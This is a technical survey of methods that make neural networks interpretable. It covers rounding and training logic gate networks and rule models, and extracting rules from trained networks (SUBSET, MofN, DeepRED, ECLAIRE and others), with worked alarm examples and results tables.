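Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced differentiable logic gate networks in 2022. Each unit has two inputs and learns which logic gate to apply to them. Two binary inputs have four combinations, and a gate outputs 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR, a gate that returns its first input, and two gates whose output is constant.

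During training, each unit outputs a weighted average of all 16 gates, using smooth versions such as ab for "a and b". The weights are positive and add up to 1. After training, rounding keeps only the gate with the largest weight in each unit, which turns the network into a circuit that hardware can run extremely fast. Speed is the main reason for building these networks, but they also provide a large-scale test of whether soft logic still works after rounding.

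Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, show how the largest weight can mislead. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.4 on "A", 0.3 on "B" and 0.3 on "A or B":

| A | B | Soft unit | "A or B" | "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The soft unit behaves most like "or", but rounding turns it into "A". The three gates overlap, so they split the weight, as similar candidates split a vote. If A is "hot" and B is "vibrating", the rounded unit ignores vibration.

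Rüttgers and colleagues instead give each unit one weight for each row of the truth table. The unit above would have weights of 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, and rounding each at 0.5 gives "or". Rounding this way always produces the gate closest to the soft unit. A unit with two inputs needs 4 weights instead of 16, and one with three inputs needs 8 instead of 256. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, stayed the same or improved.

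### Why confident gates can still round badly

Choosing the nearest gate for every unit doesn't guarantee the best circuit, because many tiny errors can add up. Gerlach (2026) proved in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that this can happen even when training has found the best possible soft network and every unit has almost all its probability on one gate.

The proof is by construction. Suppose 64% of machines need an alarm and the network must output the same number for all of them. Under squared-error loss, the best output is 0.64. The network has 1,000 units, each with a weight of 0.999 on the gate "always 0" and 0.001 on "always 1", and it multiplies the sum of the units' outputs by 0.64. The soft outputs add up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the network gives the best output, 0.64.

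Rounding sets every unit to "always 0", so the output becomes 0 and the average squared error rises from 0.23 to 0.64. Setting exactly one unit to "always 1" would have kept the output at 0.64. With a million units built the same way, each would assign 99.9999% probability to one gate, and rounding would increase the error just as much.

The theorem covers the usual losses, including cross-entropy, but only shows that such networks exist. Real networks don't consist of a thousand near-constant units whose outputs are added together. Still, it means nobody can certify a rounded circuit by checking how confident its units were. The discretization gap compares the rounded circuit with the soft network it came from. Gerlach also defines a discrete optimality gap, which compares the rounded circuit with the best circuit the same network could have become. A poorly trained soft network can have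 no discretization gap and still round to a circuit far worse than the best one.

In trained networks, a unit's confidence was a weak guide to how much fixing its gate would change the loss. Gerlach fixed one gate at a time and measured the change. It had a rank correlation of only 0.02 to 0.45 with how undecided the unit was, depending on the layer and network. A prediction from the gradient correlated much better with the change, at 0.58 to 0.99, as long as the unit kept its highest-weighted gate.

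Using the same prediction to choose a different gate failed because the prediction relies on a derivative, which describes small changes. Keeping the top gate usually changes a unit's output very little, but switching to the gate with the best predicted effect often changed it a lot, so the prediction was unreliable for making such switches. Gerlach leaves finding a better rule than "keep the largest weight" as an open problem.

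### Straight-through gradients

Rounding after training can fail because gradient descent has been improving the relaxed model rather than the hard one that will be used. The alternative is to use the hard model during training.

SYMPOL does this with the straight-through estimator, making each decision with the hard tree and using a soft substitute only for the derivatives. For the machine that overheated at 78 °C, the hard test returns 0, so the alarm is silent and the loss counts a full error. The program takes the derivative from a sigmoid instead. If the threshold is 80 °C and the width is 4 °C, the sigmoid's slope at 78 °C is 0.059 per degree. Because the slope is never zero, the threshold moves down a little at each step, and the decision changes once it passes 78 °C.

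Each node in SYMPOL also stores a score and a separate threshold for every input, and the hard tree uses only the input with the highest score. If vibration's score rises above temperature's, the node switches to the threshold stored for vibration. That threshold does not come from dividing 90 by 2, so tests like "above 45 mm/s" should not arise.

This makes training unstable, because the derivatives are those of a slightly different function from the one in use, and because changing the first test in a tree can send a large share of cases down new paths. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience before each update as training goes on, and average the gradient over larger batches. Performance fell when they removed either measure.

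*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) extends the method to tabular data and ensembles of trees. Standard algorithms choose a tree's tests greedily, one at a time, and don't revise an earlier test when a later one makes it a poor choice. Gradient descent adjusts all the tests together.

### Gradient grafting

The straight-through estimator works less well when a rule is a product. In the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification*, each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 that sets whether a condition belongs to a rule. An "and" unit multiplies the factors

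1 − w(1 − h)

where h is the condition's truth value. With w = 0 the factor is 1 and the condition has no effect. With w = 1 the factor is h. Rounding every w to 0 or 1 gives a hard rule.

Because the rule is computed as a product, the derivative for each weight is multiplied by all the other factors. After rounding, these factors can be exactly 0, so the rule "hot and vibrating" gets no correction from a machine that is neither hot nor vibrating, however wrong the rule's answer is.

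Gradient grafting combines two models that share the same weights. The hard model supplies the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and the soft model supplies the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. Suppose a machine needs an alarm, so the correct output is 1, and the loss is the squared error. The hard rule outputs 0 and the soft rule outputs 0.9. Ordinary training of the soft model would use a loss derivative of −0.2, since 0.9 is nearly right. Grafting uses −2, because the hard rule is completely wrong, and multiplies it by the soft model's derivatives with respect to the weights, which aren't zero.

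Wang and colleagues also make long products shrink more slowly by replacing a product v with 1/(1 − log v). Ten conditions that are each 0.9 true then give 0.49 instead of 0.35, and fifty give 0.16 instead of 0.005. The two versions agree at 0 and 1, so the hard rule is unaffected.

In the reported experiments, RRL outperformed other interpretable methods on ten small and four large data sets, and users could trade accuracy for a simpler model. The rules are hard, but the last layer gives each one a real-valued weight and adds up the weights of those that apply, so a reader has to do the sum to get the model's answer.

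### Annealing

A third technique starts with soft rules and hardens them gradually. NeuRules, a method from 2025 that Xu, Walter and Vreeken present in *Neural Rule Lists*, learns thresholds, rules and their order at the same time. Each condition has a lower limit a and an upper limit b:

degree of truth = 1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t))

Here t is the width, which the program shrinks during training. The condition "temperature between 80 and 200 °C" is 0.62 true at 82 °C when t is 4, 0.88 when t is 1, and 0.9997 when t is 0.25. By the end of training, the condition is close to fully true or fully false for almost every reading.

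A rule combines the degrees to which its conditions hold through a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights, degrees of 0.62 and 0.60 give 0.61. While the conditions are soft, this "and" can lead to a different decision than a hard "and" would. For instance, 0.9 and 0.45 give 0.60, so the rule passes even though the second condition fails. The problem fades as the degrees approach 0 or 1.

Each rule also has a priority. In the finished list, the highest-priority rule that applies gives the answer. During training, several rules contribute to each answer, and their shares become more unequal until one rule determines the answer alone.

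The final step can still introduce error because it gives every condition with a weight above zero full force in the hard rule. Xu and colleagues add a small constant to the harmonic mean to keep gradients from vanishing, but this makes conditions with tiny weights count for less than they should in the soft rule. If a true condition has a weight of 1, a false one has a weight of 0.001 and the constant is also 0.001, the soft rule has a truth value of 0.5, while the hard rule is false. The soft and hard rules are therefore guaranteed to match only if each weight is either zero or well above the constant.

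On the heart-disease data, the first three rules have three conditions each. The second predicts disease for women aged 45.5 to 66.4 without chest pain. Xu and colleagues argue that earlier neural methods, including RRL, return overly complex rules because nothing removes unnecessary conditions. In NeuRules, the gradient lowers the weight of a condition that fails when the rule should apply, which shortens the rule without a separate penalty for length.

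The reported gains of NeuRules over earlier methods are consistent, though not on every data set. It scored higher than RRL on six of seven data sets covering income, credit, malware, reoffending and intensive care, by 0.01 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. For intensive-care patients with Covid, it scored 0.57, compared with 0.63 for RRL and 0.64 for RIPPER, a much older method that builds its rules by heuristic search.

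### Random gates and frozen gates

Training a logic gate network involves choosing one of 16 gates for each unit. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) draw each unit's gate at random in every training step. They add Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each gate's weight and use the gate with the highest total, so the probability of choosing a gate equals its weight. The unit with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would be "A" in 40% of steps, "B" in 30% and "A or B" in 30%. They compute the derivatives from a soft mixture of the gates, as in the straight-through method.

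With noise added during training, a unit that divides its weight between gates gives unpredictable outputs, so training favours units that concentrate it on one. Yousefi and colleagues also prove that the noise acts approximately like a penalty on sharp curvature in the loss. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights, such as rounding, do little harm.

The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Without noise, rounding could lower accuracy by about three percentage points, and this gap was larger in deeper networks. About half the gates were still as unsettled as before training. With noise, every gate settled, the gap shrank by 98%, and training was 4.5 times faster. Noise alone reduced the gap, and using hard gates in the forward pass reduced it further but slowed training slightly. The best setting reached 57.8% accuracy.

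Another option is to make some gates hard before training ends, so that the rest of the network can adapt to them. Gerlach compared several schedules on CIFAR-10 with four convolutional gate networks, which apply the same small circuits across an image. The figures are the accuracy of the final hard circuits, in percent:

| Schedule | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S | TreeLogicNet-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
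| Round after training | 64.6 | 67.7 | 59.3 | 70.5 |
| Freeze every gate at once, then continue | 66.4 | 69.3 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| Freeze a gate when the gradient predicts no harm | 66.3 | 69.3 | 60.8 | 71.3 |
| Freeze a gate when its weights settle | 64.1 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 71.0 |

Freezing all the gates at once and continuing to train gained 0.7 to 1.8 points over rounding them at the end. Gerlach's more careful schedule did about as well. Spending time training with hard gates seems to matter much more than the order in which they become hard.

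### Networks that are Łukasiewicz formulas

All these methods approximate a hard model during training. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, works with units that are logical formulas exactly, including for degrees of truth. Each unit adds its weighted inputs and a bias, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Suppose p inputs have a weight of 1, n inputs have a weight of −1 and all others have a weight of 0. Then the unit computes

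- the Łukasiewicz "and" if the bias is 1 − p
- the Łukasiewicz "or" if the bias is n

with "not" in front of each input whose weight is −1. For two of the alarm's conditions, this gives:

| Formula | Weight on "hot" | Weight on "vibrating" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot and vibrating | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| hot or vibrating | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hot and not vibrating | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| hot or not vibrating | 1 | −1 | 1 |

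A unit with whole-number weights matches a single "and" or "or" only if its bias is also right. With three true-or-false inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −1, the unit outputs 1 when at least two inputs are true, like the fine-tuned alarm, and no single "and" or "or" does that. Leandro's procedure then splits the unit into two-input pieces and keeps the version closest to the original. One candidate is "(hot or vibrating) and low oil pressure", which is wrong in one of the eight cases. It doesn't sound the alarm for a hot, vibrating machine with normal oil pressure, which is the case the engineer wrote the alarm for.

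Leandro compares three ways of forcing the weights to whole numbers:

- **Levenberg–Marquardt training** uses information about curvature to take large, accurate steps, while a smooth function pulls the weights towards whole numbers. It may stop before they get there. Leandro adds shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it, and the unit that joins the two paths is always an exact "and" or "or" if its bias is −1 or 0.
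- **Straight-through training** computes with rounded weights. Anything between −1/3 and 1/3 becomes 0, and the rest becomes 1 or −1.
- **A penalty** adds |w| and w²(1 − w²) to the loss for each weight. The first term pushes weights to zero. The second is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and largest at about ±0.71. The program rounds whatever is left at the end.

Each method had ten trials on six standard data sets. The table gives the average accuracy in percent. Its last column counts the Levenberg–Marquardt trials that reached whole numbers, which the other two methods reached in every trial.

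| Data set | Levenberg–Marquardt | Straight-through | Penalty | Reached whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease | 57.0 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 9 of 10 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5 | 60.0 | 55.8 | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1 | 70.4 | 67.1 | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4 | 63.2 | 47.2 | 10 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2 | 57.2 | 63.2 | 0 of 10 |

These accuracies are low. On every data set except MONK-1, the penalty method scored the same in all ten trials because its networks gave the same answer for every input. The 63.2% for Levenberg–Marquardt on breast cancer comes from networks that never became formulas. The shortcuts did help on heart disease, where no trial reached whole numbers without them.

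Only one experiment produced a formula that needed no approximation. On MONK-3, an artificial problem about robots, one trial produced "not (body shape or jacket colour)", with an accuracy of 97.2%. "Body shape" and "jacket colour" each stand for one particular value, which the printed formula doesn't name. A missing clause explains the remaining errors better than noisy labels, which is Leandro's explanation. MONK-3 accepts robots whose body is not octagonal and whose jacket is not blue, and also any robot with a green jacket and a sword. If the formula's two values are "octagonal" and "blue", it wrongly rejects the 12 robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body. They make up 2.8% of the 432 possible robots, which matches the error rate.

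Leandro also presents a five-input formula for heart disease, found by the penalty method, with an accuracy of 85.0%. That doesn't fit the main results, in which all ten penalty trials scored 60.0%. So far, the method has seldom succeeded, though it offers an exact reading when it does.

An exact formula can also mislead a reader when its inputs are degrees of truth, because the Łukasiewicz "and" can stay below 0.5 even when both readings are past their thresholds.

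### Size, length and names

A classifier with no gap can still be unreadable. The main network of Yousefi and colleagues has 12 layers of 256,000 gates, or about three million gates in total. Inspecting each gate for one second would take five weeks nonstop, and would still not show what the gates do together.

The form of the rules also affects their length. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that joins pairs of alternatives, such as "(a₁ or a₂) and (a₃ or a₄)". With ten pairs, the rule lists 20 conditions. Rewritten as an "or" of "ands", it has 1,024 alternatives with ten conditions each. RRL can learn the short form because its layers contain both "and" and "or" units. A method that produces only ordinary rule sets, which are "ors" of "ands", would have to find the long form.

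People can find faults in a hard tree by reading it if the tree is small and its inputs have clear meanings. Marton and colleagues trained SYMPOL to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava. It succeeded every time, but the tree never tested for the goal. It avoided lava and kept an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall. The researchers could see from the tree that this policy would fail on other layouts, and the agent got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. A new tree, trained with the goal and lava in random positions, tested for the goal and solved the task. The researchers could read both trees because every test checked for a particular object in a square next to the agent.

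Intermediate conclusions don't have that advantage. If training has made the "worn bearing" unit respond to a slow fan, rounding turns it into a crisp rule about fan speed, still labelled "worn bearing". The gap can still be zero, because the soft unit was mislabelled in the same way. Gates in a logic gate network don't have labels, since each takes its inputs from two randomly chosen gates in the layer before.

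## Extracting rules from the weights and units

Unlike rounding, rule extraction keeps the trained network in use and produces separate rules to describe it, so fidelity is essential. Decompositional extraction finds the conditions that switch on each hidden or output unit, then combines them into rules that link the network's inputs to its answer. In their review, El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted 81 rule-extraction methods, both decompositional and black-box. Most suit only networks with few layers.

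### Searching for links that exceed the bias

The most direct approach, which Towell and Shavlik call SUBSET, searches for sets of links whose weights add up to more than the unit's bias. It treats each input as true or false, so a link contributes either its whole weight or nothing.

The fine-tuned alarm has weights of 3.1 on "hot", 2.9 on "vibrating" and 3.0 on "low oil pressure", with a bias of 4.5. No single link exceeds the bias, but every pair does, with sums of 6.0, 6.1 and 5.9. All three links together also exceed it, but SUBSET drops that rule because the pairs already cover it. Three rules remain:

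- if hot and vibrating, alarm
- if hot and low oil pressure, alarm
- if vibrating and low oil pressure, alarm

SUBSET runs a second search for links with negative weights. Suppose a maintenance switch has a weight of −3. When the switch is on, two true conditions are no longer enough, since 6.1 − 3 is only 3.1. Three are still enough, since 9 − 3 is 6. SUBSET therefore adds "and not in maintenance" to each of the three rules and keeps a fourth rule for machines that meet all three conditions. Together, the four rules require at least three of four conditions (hot, vibrating, low oil pressure, not in maintenance), but SUBSET doesn't look for such patterns.

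The search soon becomes impossible because a unit with n links has 2ⁿ sets of links. In the promoter network, each unit on the first level has links from 228 inputs, so it has more than 10⁶⁸ sets. Researchers therefore limit the search. Saito and Nakano (1988) allowed at most four conditions per rule but still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs, according to Towell and Shavlik. Towell and Shavlik instead limited the number of rules that SUBSET could find for each unit.

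### MofN

Towell and Shavlik's own method, MofN, looks for M-of-N rules directly. It treats conditions with similar weights as interchangeable, so it can count how many are true without considering every combination. To show all six steps, suppose the alarm also has weak links from "humid" and "noisy", with weights of 0.1 and 0.2.

1. **Cluster the links by weight.** MofN keeps merging the two closest clusters until none are within 0.25 of each other. The alarm ends up with one cluster of three links near 3 and another of two weak links.
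2. **Average the weights in each cluster.** The three main links get a weight of 3.0 and the weak ones 0.15.
3. **Eliminate clusters that don't matter.** The main links can add up to 0, 3, 6 or 9. The weak ones add at most 0.3, which can't move any of these sums across 4.5, so MofN removes them. It also tries removing each cluster on every training example, and drops those that never change whether the unit is on.
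4. **Re-fit the biases.** Averaging and elimination can change when a unit switches on, so MofN freezes the weights and retrains the biases with a steeper sigmoid. For the alarm, any bias between 3 and 6 gives the same true-or-false rule, so 4.5 can stay.
5. **Write the rule.** The alarm sounds if 3.0 × (number of true conditions) is greater than 4.5.
6. **Simplify.** Since 4.5 / 3.0 is 1.5, the rule becomes "at least 2 of hot, vibrating and low oil pressure".

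Like the rounded alarm, this rule misses the machine at 91.8 °C whose other two readings fell just short of their limits. MofN counts only one condition as true, for a total of 3.0. Lowering the bias below 3 would correct this case, but the alarm would then sound for every machine that meets any one condition.

Simplification is harder when a unit has several clusters. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that switches on when

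5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10

This weighted sum becomes three rules: two of the first group, one of the first and two of the second, or all three of the second. If a unit needs more than five such rules, MofN leaves the weighted sum as it is.

MofN is much faster than SUBSET because its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially. But MofN depends on the weights forming clusters. Weights in KBANN networks tend to cluster because every condition in the original rules starts with a weight of 4 or −4. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper on the same method, warns that networks with random starting weights violate its assumptions.

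### MofN's assumptions

MofN assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. This assumption is reasonable for the DNA networks but fails for the alarm whenever readings are close to their thresholds.

MofN also assumes that training doesn't change what units mean. If it does, an extracted rule can describe the network's behavior correctly but give a unit the wrong name. In the earlier example, where a "worn bearing" unit had learned to respond to a slow fan, MofN might produce "worn bearing if the fan is slow, or if the machine vibrates and has low oil pressure". A mechanic would see at once that the label is wrong, because fan speed is a sensor reading with a familiar meaning.

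Extraction helps ground the label by showing the mechanic which inputs it now depends on. This is harder for a unit deeper in the network, because its conditions are the labelled conclusions of other rules, whose meanings may also have shifted. Towell and Shavlik suggest that software should at least flag rules for review when their meaning has changed a lot.

### The promoter and splice-junction tests

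Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on the promoter and splice-junction tasks, using all 106 promoter examples and a random 1,000 of the 3,190 splice-junction examples. They ran tenfold cross-validation ten times, each time dividing the examples into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine.

SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN extracted nine rules from a network trained on all the promoter examples, whereas the experts had started with 14.

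These nine rules are short but not always easy to use. One classifies a sequence as a promoter if it has both binding regions, and the other eight describe the regions. Three of the eight are plain rules or M-of-N rules, such as one that requires at least two of three letters and forbids certain other letters at the same three positions. The other five are still weighted sums, such as one that multiplies the numbers of matches to three patterns by 3.8, 3.0 and −3.0 and checks whether the total exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky", though far more comprehensible than the network's 3,000 links.

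On promoters, MofN's rules were about as accurate as the networks on new examples, and significantly more accurate than SUBSET's rules and those of three symbolic learning methods. On splice junctions, they made slightly fewer errors than the networks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two of the symbolic methods did about as well there, and SUBSET was much worse. (Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version of SUBSET and describe it as a "straw man", although they considered such methods the state of the art.)

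Extracted rules can be more accurate than the network they came from because extraction removes weak links that fit chance patterns in the training data. Towell and Shavlik found some evidence for this. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the promoter networks improved but the extracted rules hardly changed, and the rules were no longer more accurate than the networks.

The fidelity results look excellent until they are split by whether the network was right. All the figures are for training examples:

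| Agreement with the network | MofN, promoters | SUBSET, promoters | MofN, splice junctions | SUBSET, splice junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 99% | 87% | 93% | 86% |
| When the network was right | 98% | 90% | 95% | 87% |
| When the network was wrong | 10% | 24% | 31% | 38% |

(One of the promoter figures for MofN must be slightly off, since an average of 98% and 10% cannot be 99%.)

The networks made few errors on their training examples, so overall fidelity mostly reflects cases where the network and the rules were both right. MofN's rules disagreed with the network on 90% of the training examples that the network got wrong. Because the promoter task has only two possible answers, the rules were right on those examples.

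This is good for replacing the network with rules, but bad for finding out why the network fails. An engineer investigating false alarms would get rules that mostly don't reproduce them. Fidelity is also likely to be lower on new examples, because networks make more errors on them. If the promoter network was wrong on 7.5% of new sequences, as in Towell and Shavlik's other tests, and the rates of 98% and 10% still held, fidelity would drop to about 91%.

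### Tests with known rules

Nobody knows the true rules for promoters, so Towell and Shavlik also used the first two MONKS problems, which concern the same 432 robots as MONK-3. In the first, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In the second, it belongs if exactly two of its six features have their specified values. The second problem requires 15 ordinary rules with six conditions each, but an M-of-N rule can express it as "at least two of the six, and not at least three".

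The researchers damaged the correct rules, built a network from them, and trained it on more and more robots until the network and both sets of extracted rules classified all 432 correctly. In every case but one, MofN's rules needed fewer training examples than the network. MofN recovered the original rules in four of five versions of the first problem and added some useless conditions in the fifth. On the second problem, it found the correct rules whenever it succeeded. SUBSET sometimes needed fewer examples than the network, but in one version of the first problem it never found a correct set of rules, even though the network reliably learned the task from half the robots.

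These results show that MofN can recover a rule when the network has learned one that fits the M-of-N form, but not what happens when no short rule describes what the network has learned.

### Why rules multiply in deeper networks

In *DeepRED*, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen note that most research on extraction had focused on networks with a single hidden layer. DeepRED handles several layers by working backwards from the answer. It uses decision trees to find rules that predict the answer from the last hidden layer, such as "if unit p is above 0.6 and unit q is above 0.3, predict alarm". It then trains more trees to predict each of these conditions from the layer before, and repeats this until every condition refers to an input.

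Each substitution can multiply the number of rules. Suppose that three alternative rules describe when "p above 0.6" is true, and another three describe "q above 0.3". The original rule needs both conditions, so it becomes 3 × 3 = 9 rules, one for each pairing. If each alternative has two conditions, the nine rules have four conditions each, and the next substitution multiplies each rule by 3⁴, or 81:

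| Substitutions | Rules | Conditions per rule | Trees each rule depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 729 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,782,969 | 16 | 14 |

In practice, many of these rules contradict themselves or repeat others, so a program can delete them, but the number of rules still grows exponentially in the worst case.

Errors also accumulate, because each tree only approximates the condition it replaces. If each tree were right for 98% of machines and the trees' errors were independent, all 14 trees behind a rule would be right for only 75% of machines. The rule would be right somewhat more often, because an error in one condition doesn't change the result when another condition is false.

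### Adding rules instead of multiplying them

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this multiplication with a method called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's final answer from that layer's activations. It then treats the whole if-part of each rule as a single yes-or-no label. For the rule above, it labels each training machine by whether p is above 0.6 and q is above 0.3, then learns rules that predict this label directly from temperature, vibration and oil pressure.

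ECLAIRE adds the input rules for each hidden-layer rule to the final set. It never replaces the two conditions separately, so it has no alternatives to pair up. Each final rule depends on just two approximations, however deep the network is. With the tree-learning program C5.0, the running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples and m the largest number of units in a layer.

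The researchers compared ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0, and with REM-D, a more efficient relative of DeepRED. Each cell gives the average number of rules, the fidelity and the running time over five splits of the data:

| Task (hidden layers) | DeepRED variant | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, artificial (3) | 9,150; 88.1%; 391 s | 3,337; 88.2%; 116 s | 87; 91.4%; 4 s |
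| Breast cancer, receptor type (2) | 4,141; 92.3%; 329 s | 1,573; 92.3%; 155 s | 48; 94.7%; 61 s |
| Breast cancer, tissue type (2) | 599; 89.3%; 523 s | 71; 89.4%; 129 s | 30; 89.4%; 54 s |
| MAGIC, gamma rays (3) | 5,143; 81.0%; 708 s | 3,617; 81.1%; 356 s | 396; 87.4%; 58 s |
| MiniBooNE, neutrinos (5) | 263; 86.4%; 3,983 s | 1,183; 87.3%; 2,981 s | 1,485; 94.6%; 2,931 s |
| Letters of the alphabet (2) | 16,203; 4.1%; 2,849 s | 13,144; 4.0%; 1,577 s | 1,219; 55.7%; 473 s |

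ECLAIRE had the highest fidelity on every task except tissue type, where it tied with REM-D. Its rule sets also varied much less in size. On the XOR task, the standard deviation was 16 rules for ECLAIRE and 16,010 for the DeepRED variant. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this difference in variation to multiplication, because a small difference between two trees affects every combination that includes them.

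The comparison has two limitations. The researchers stopped any run that took more than six hours, so on the larger tasks they could run the older methods only with coarse trees that ignored small groups of examples. These coarse trees explain the low rule counts on MiniBooNE and probably contributed to the results on letters, which were no better than guessing among 26 classes. The researchers also reported the setting that scored best on the test data, so all three methods look somewhat better than they would on new data.

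ECLAIRE's rule sets can still be far longer than the pattern they describe. In the XOR task, each example has ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Two rules and a default can state this. The network was right 96.6% of the time, so it had nearly learned the pattern, but ECLAIRE extracted 87 rules on average. A reader could see that the rules seldom used the other eight inputs, but would still have to work out the pattern from the rules.

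The rules also classify by majority vote, so a person simulating the MiniBooNE rules by hand would have to check all 1,485, with about six conditions each, and count the votes. Using half the training data roughly halves the number of rules and lowers fidelity by less than half a percentage point, but more than 700 rules would remain.

Looking inside the network produced better rules on some tasks but not all. Rules that C5.0 learned only from the network's answers were useless on the XOR task, because neither of the two important inputs is informative alone. On MiniBooNE, C5.0 reached 94.1% fidelity with 151 rules, while ECLAIRE, which looks inside the network, scored half a point higher with a tenth as many. On letters, C5.0's rules reached 60.3% fidelity, higher than ECLAIRE's.

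ECLAIRE's final rules also leave out the hidden units. They describe which inputs lead to which answer, but an engineer could not use them to check whether a unit still represents "worn bearing". DeepRED's intermediate rules contain that information until the program eliminates them by substitution.

### Fewer rules with harder conditions

Extraction can produce fewer rules if it allows more complicated conditions. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains networks whose activation functions are adjustable polynomial curves. The method finds the points where each curve turns or starts bending the other way, and uses them to divide the unit's range into intervals. A statement such as "this unit is in its second interval" then becomes a condition on a weighted sum of the inputs. The method combines these conditions into rules and keeps a small selection that covers most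 of the training data.

On the MAGIC task, this gave 24 to 46 rules, compared with ECLAIRE's 396. The best version was 84.4% accurate, and ECLAIRE was 84.6% accurate. (*Bern2Edge* lists ECLAIRE's fidelity on MAGIC as 89.4%, but that is its result for the breast-cancer tissue task. The MAGIC figure is 87.4%.)

Comparing rule counts overstates the difference in readability. An ECLAIRE condition compares one input with a number. A *Bern2Edge* condition can require that a weighted sum of three inputs fall between two limits, as in "temperature plus twice the vibration minus three times the oil pressure is between 85 and 95". A separate decision tree handles any input that no rule covers, so a reader has to understand the tree too.

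### Converting a ReLU network into a tree

All these methods approximate the network, but some networks can be converted exactly. A ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, passing its input sum along unchanged. With a given set of units on, the network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs. A decision tree can therefore test which units are on, then apply the corresponding sum at each leaf.

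Take an alarm with two ReLU units. The first outputs the number of degrees above 80 °C, or zero. The second does the same for vibration above 5 mm/s. The alarm sounds if the first output plus four times the second is greater than 6. With T for temperature and v for vibration, the tree has four branches:

| First unit | Second unit | The alarm sounds if |
|---|---|---|
| off (T ≤ 80) | off (v ≤ 5) | never |
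| on (T > 80) | off (v ≤ 5) | T > 86 |
| off (T ≤ 80) | on (v > 5) | v > 6.5 |
| on (T > 80) | on (v > 5) | T + 4v > 106 |

A machine at 84 °C and 6 mm/s is in the last branch. Its total is 84 + 24 = 108, so the alarm sounds. The network gets 4 from the first unit and 1 from the second, and 4 + 4 × 1 = 8, which is greater than 6. The tree and the network agree on every possible machine, even where the network is wrong, so fidelity is 100%.

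The example also shows why units in later layers are hard to label. The output unit has one set of weights and one cutoff, but its effective test is "above 86 °C" for some machines, "above 6.5 mm/s" for others and a mixture of the two for the rest, so no single threshold describes it.

The number of branches can double with every unit. Thirty ReLU units have 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of on and off. With few inputs, most of these combinations are impossible. If all 30 units are in one layer and take only the alarm's three sensor readings, at most 4,526 can occur. But a second layer of 30 units can divide each of those regions into as many as 4,526 more, so the upper limit rises to about 20 million. With 30 or more inputs, a single layer of 30 units can produce all 2³⁰ combinations.

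A person could still trace one decision through such a tree, but one layer would take 30 tests, and each test could involve a weighted sum of all the inputs. The conversion also depends on ReLU's straight segments. A sigmoid unit curves everywhere, so no finite tree of this kind reproduces the fine-tuned alarm's score exactly.

### Units small enough to enumerate

Another way to get exact rules is to restrict the network before training. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) builds networks from small blocks that each take at most nine true-or-false inputs and give one true-or-false output. A block can contain real-valued weights and more than one layer, but it has at most 2⁹ = 512 possible input combinations, so a program can try them all and record the outputs in a truth table. A standard algorithm then finds a shortest "or" of "ands"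 that matches the table.

For the alarm's three conditions, the table would have only eight rows and would give the same three pairs that SUBSET found. Here, though, the network turns every reading into true or false before it reaches a block. A vibration reading just below its limit can't influence the answer, so there is no leakage and the rule is right for every machine.

Background knowledge can shorten the rules. In an example from Benamira and colleagues, a block for predicting income responds to people who were born in the UK, not born in the US, did not go to university and are not married. Nobody is born in both countries, so the program can treat the impossible rows of the table as either true or false, which lets it drop "not born in the US" without changing the answer for any real person.

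Exact rules can still be too long or too numerous to read. Benamira and colleagues estimate that a rule with n inputs takes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ logic gates on average before simplification, which is 2,304 for nine inputs. On two genetic datasets with more than 20,000 features each, their networks produced 1,064 and 9,472 rules. At one minute per rule, reading all 9,472 would take almost 160 hours. The final answer also depends on a weighted sum of all the rules that apply.

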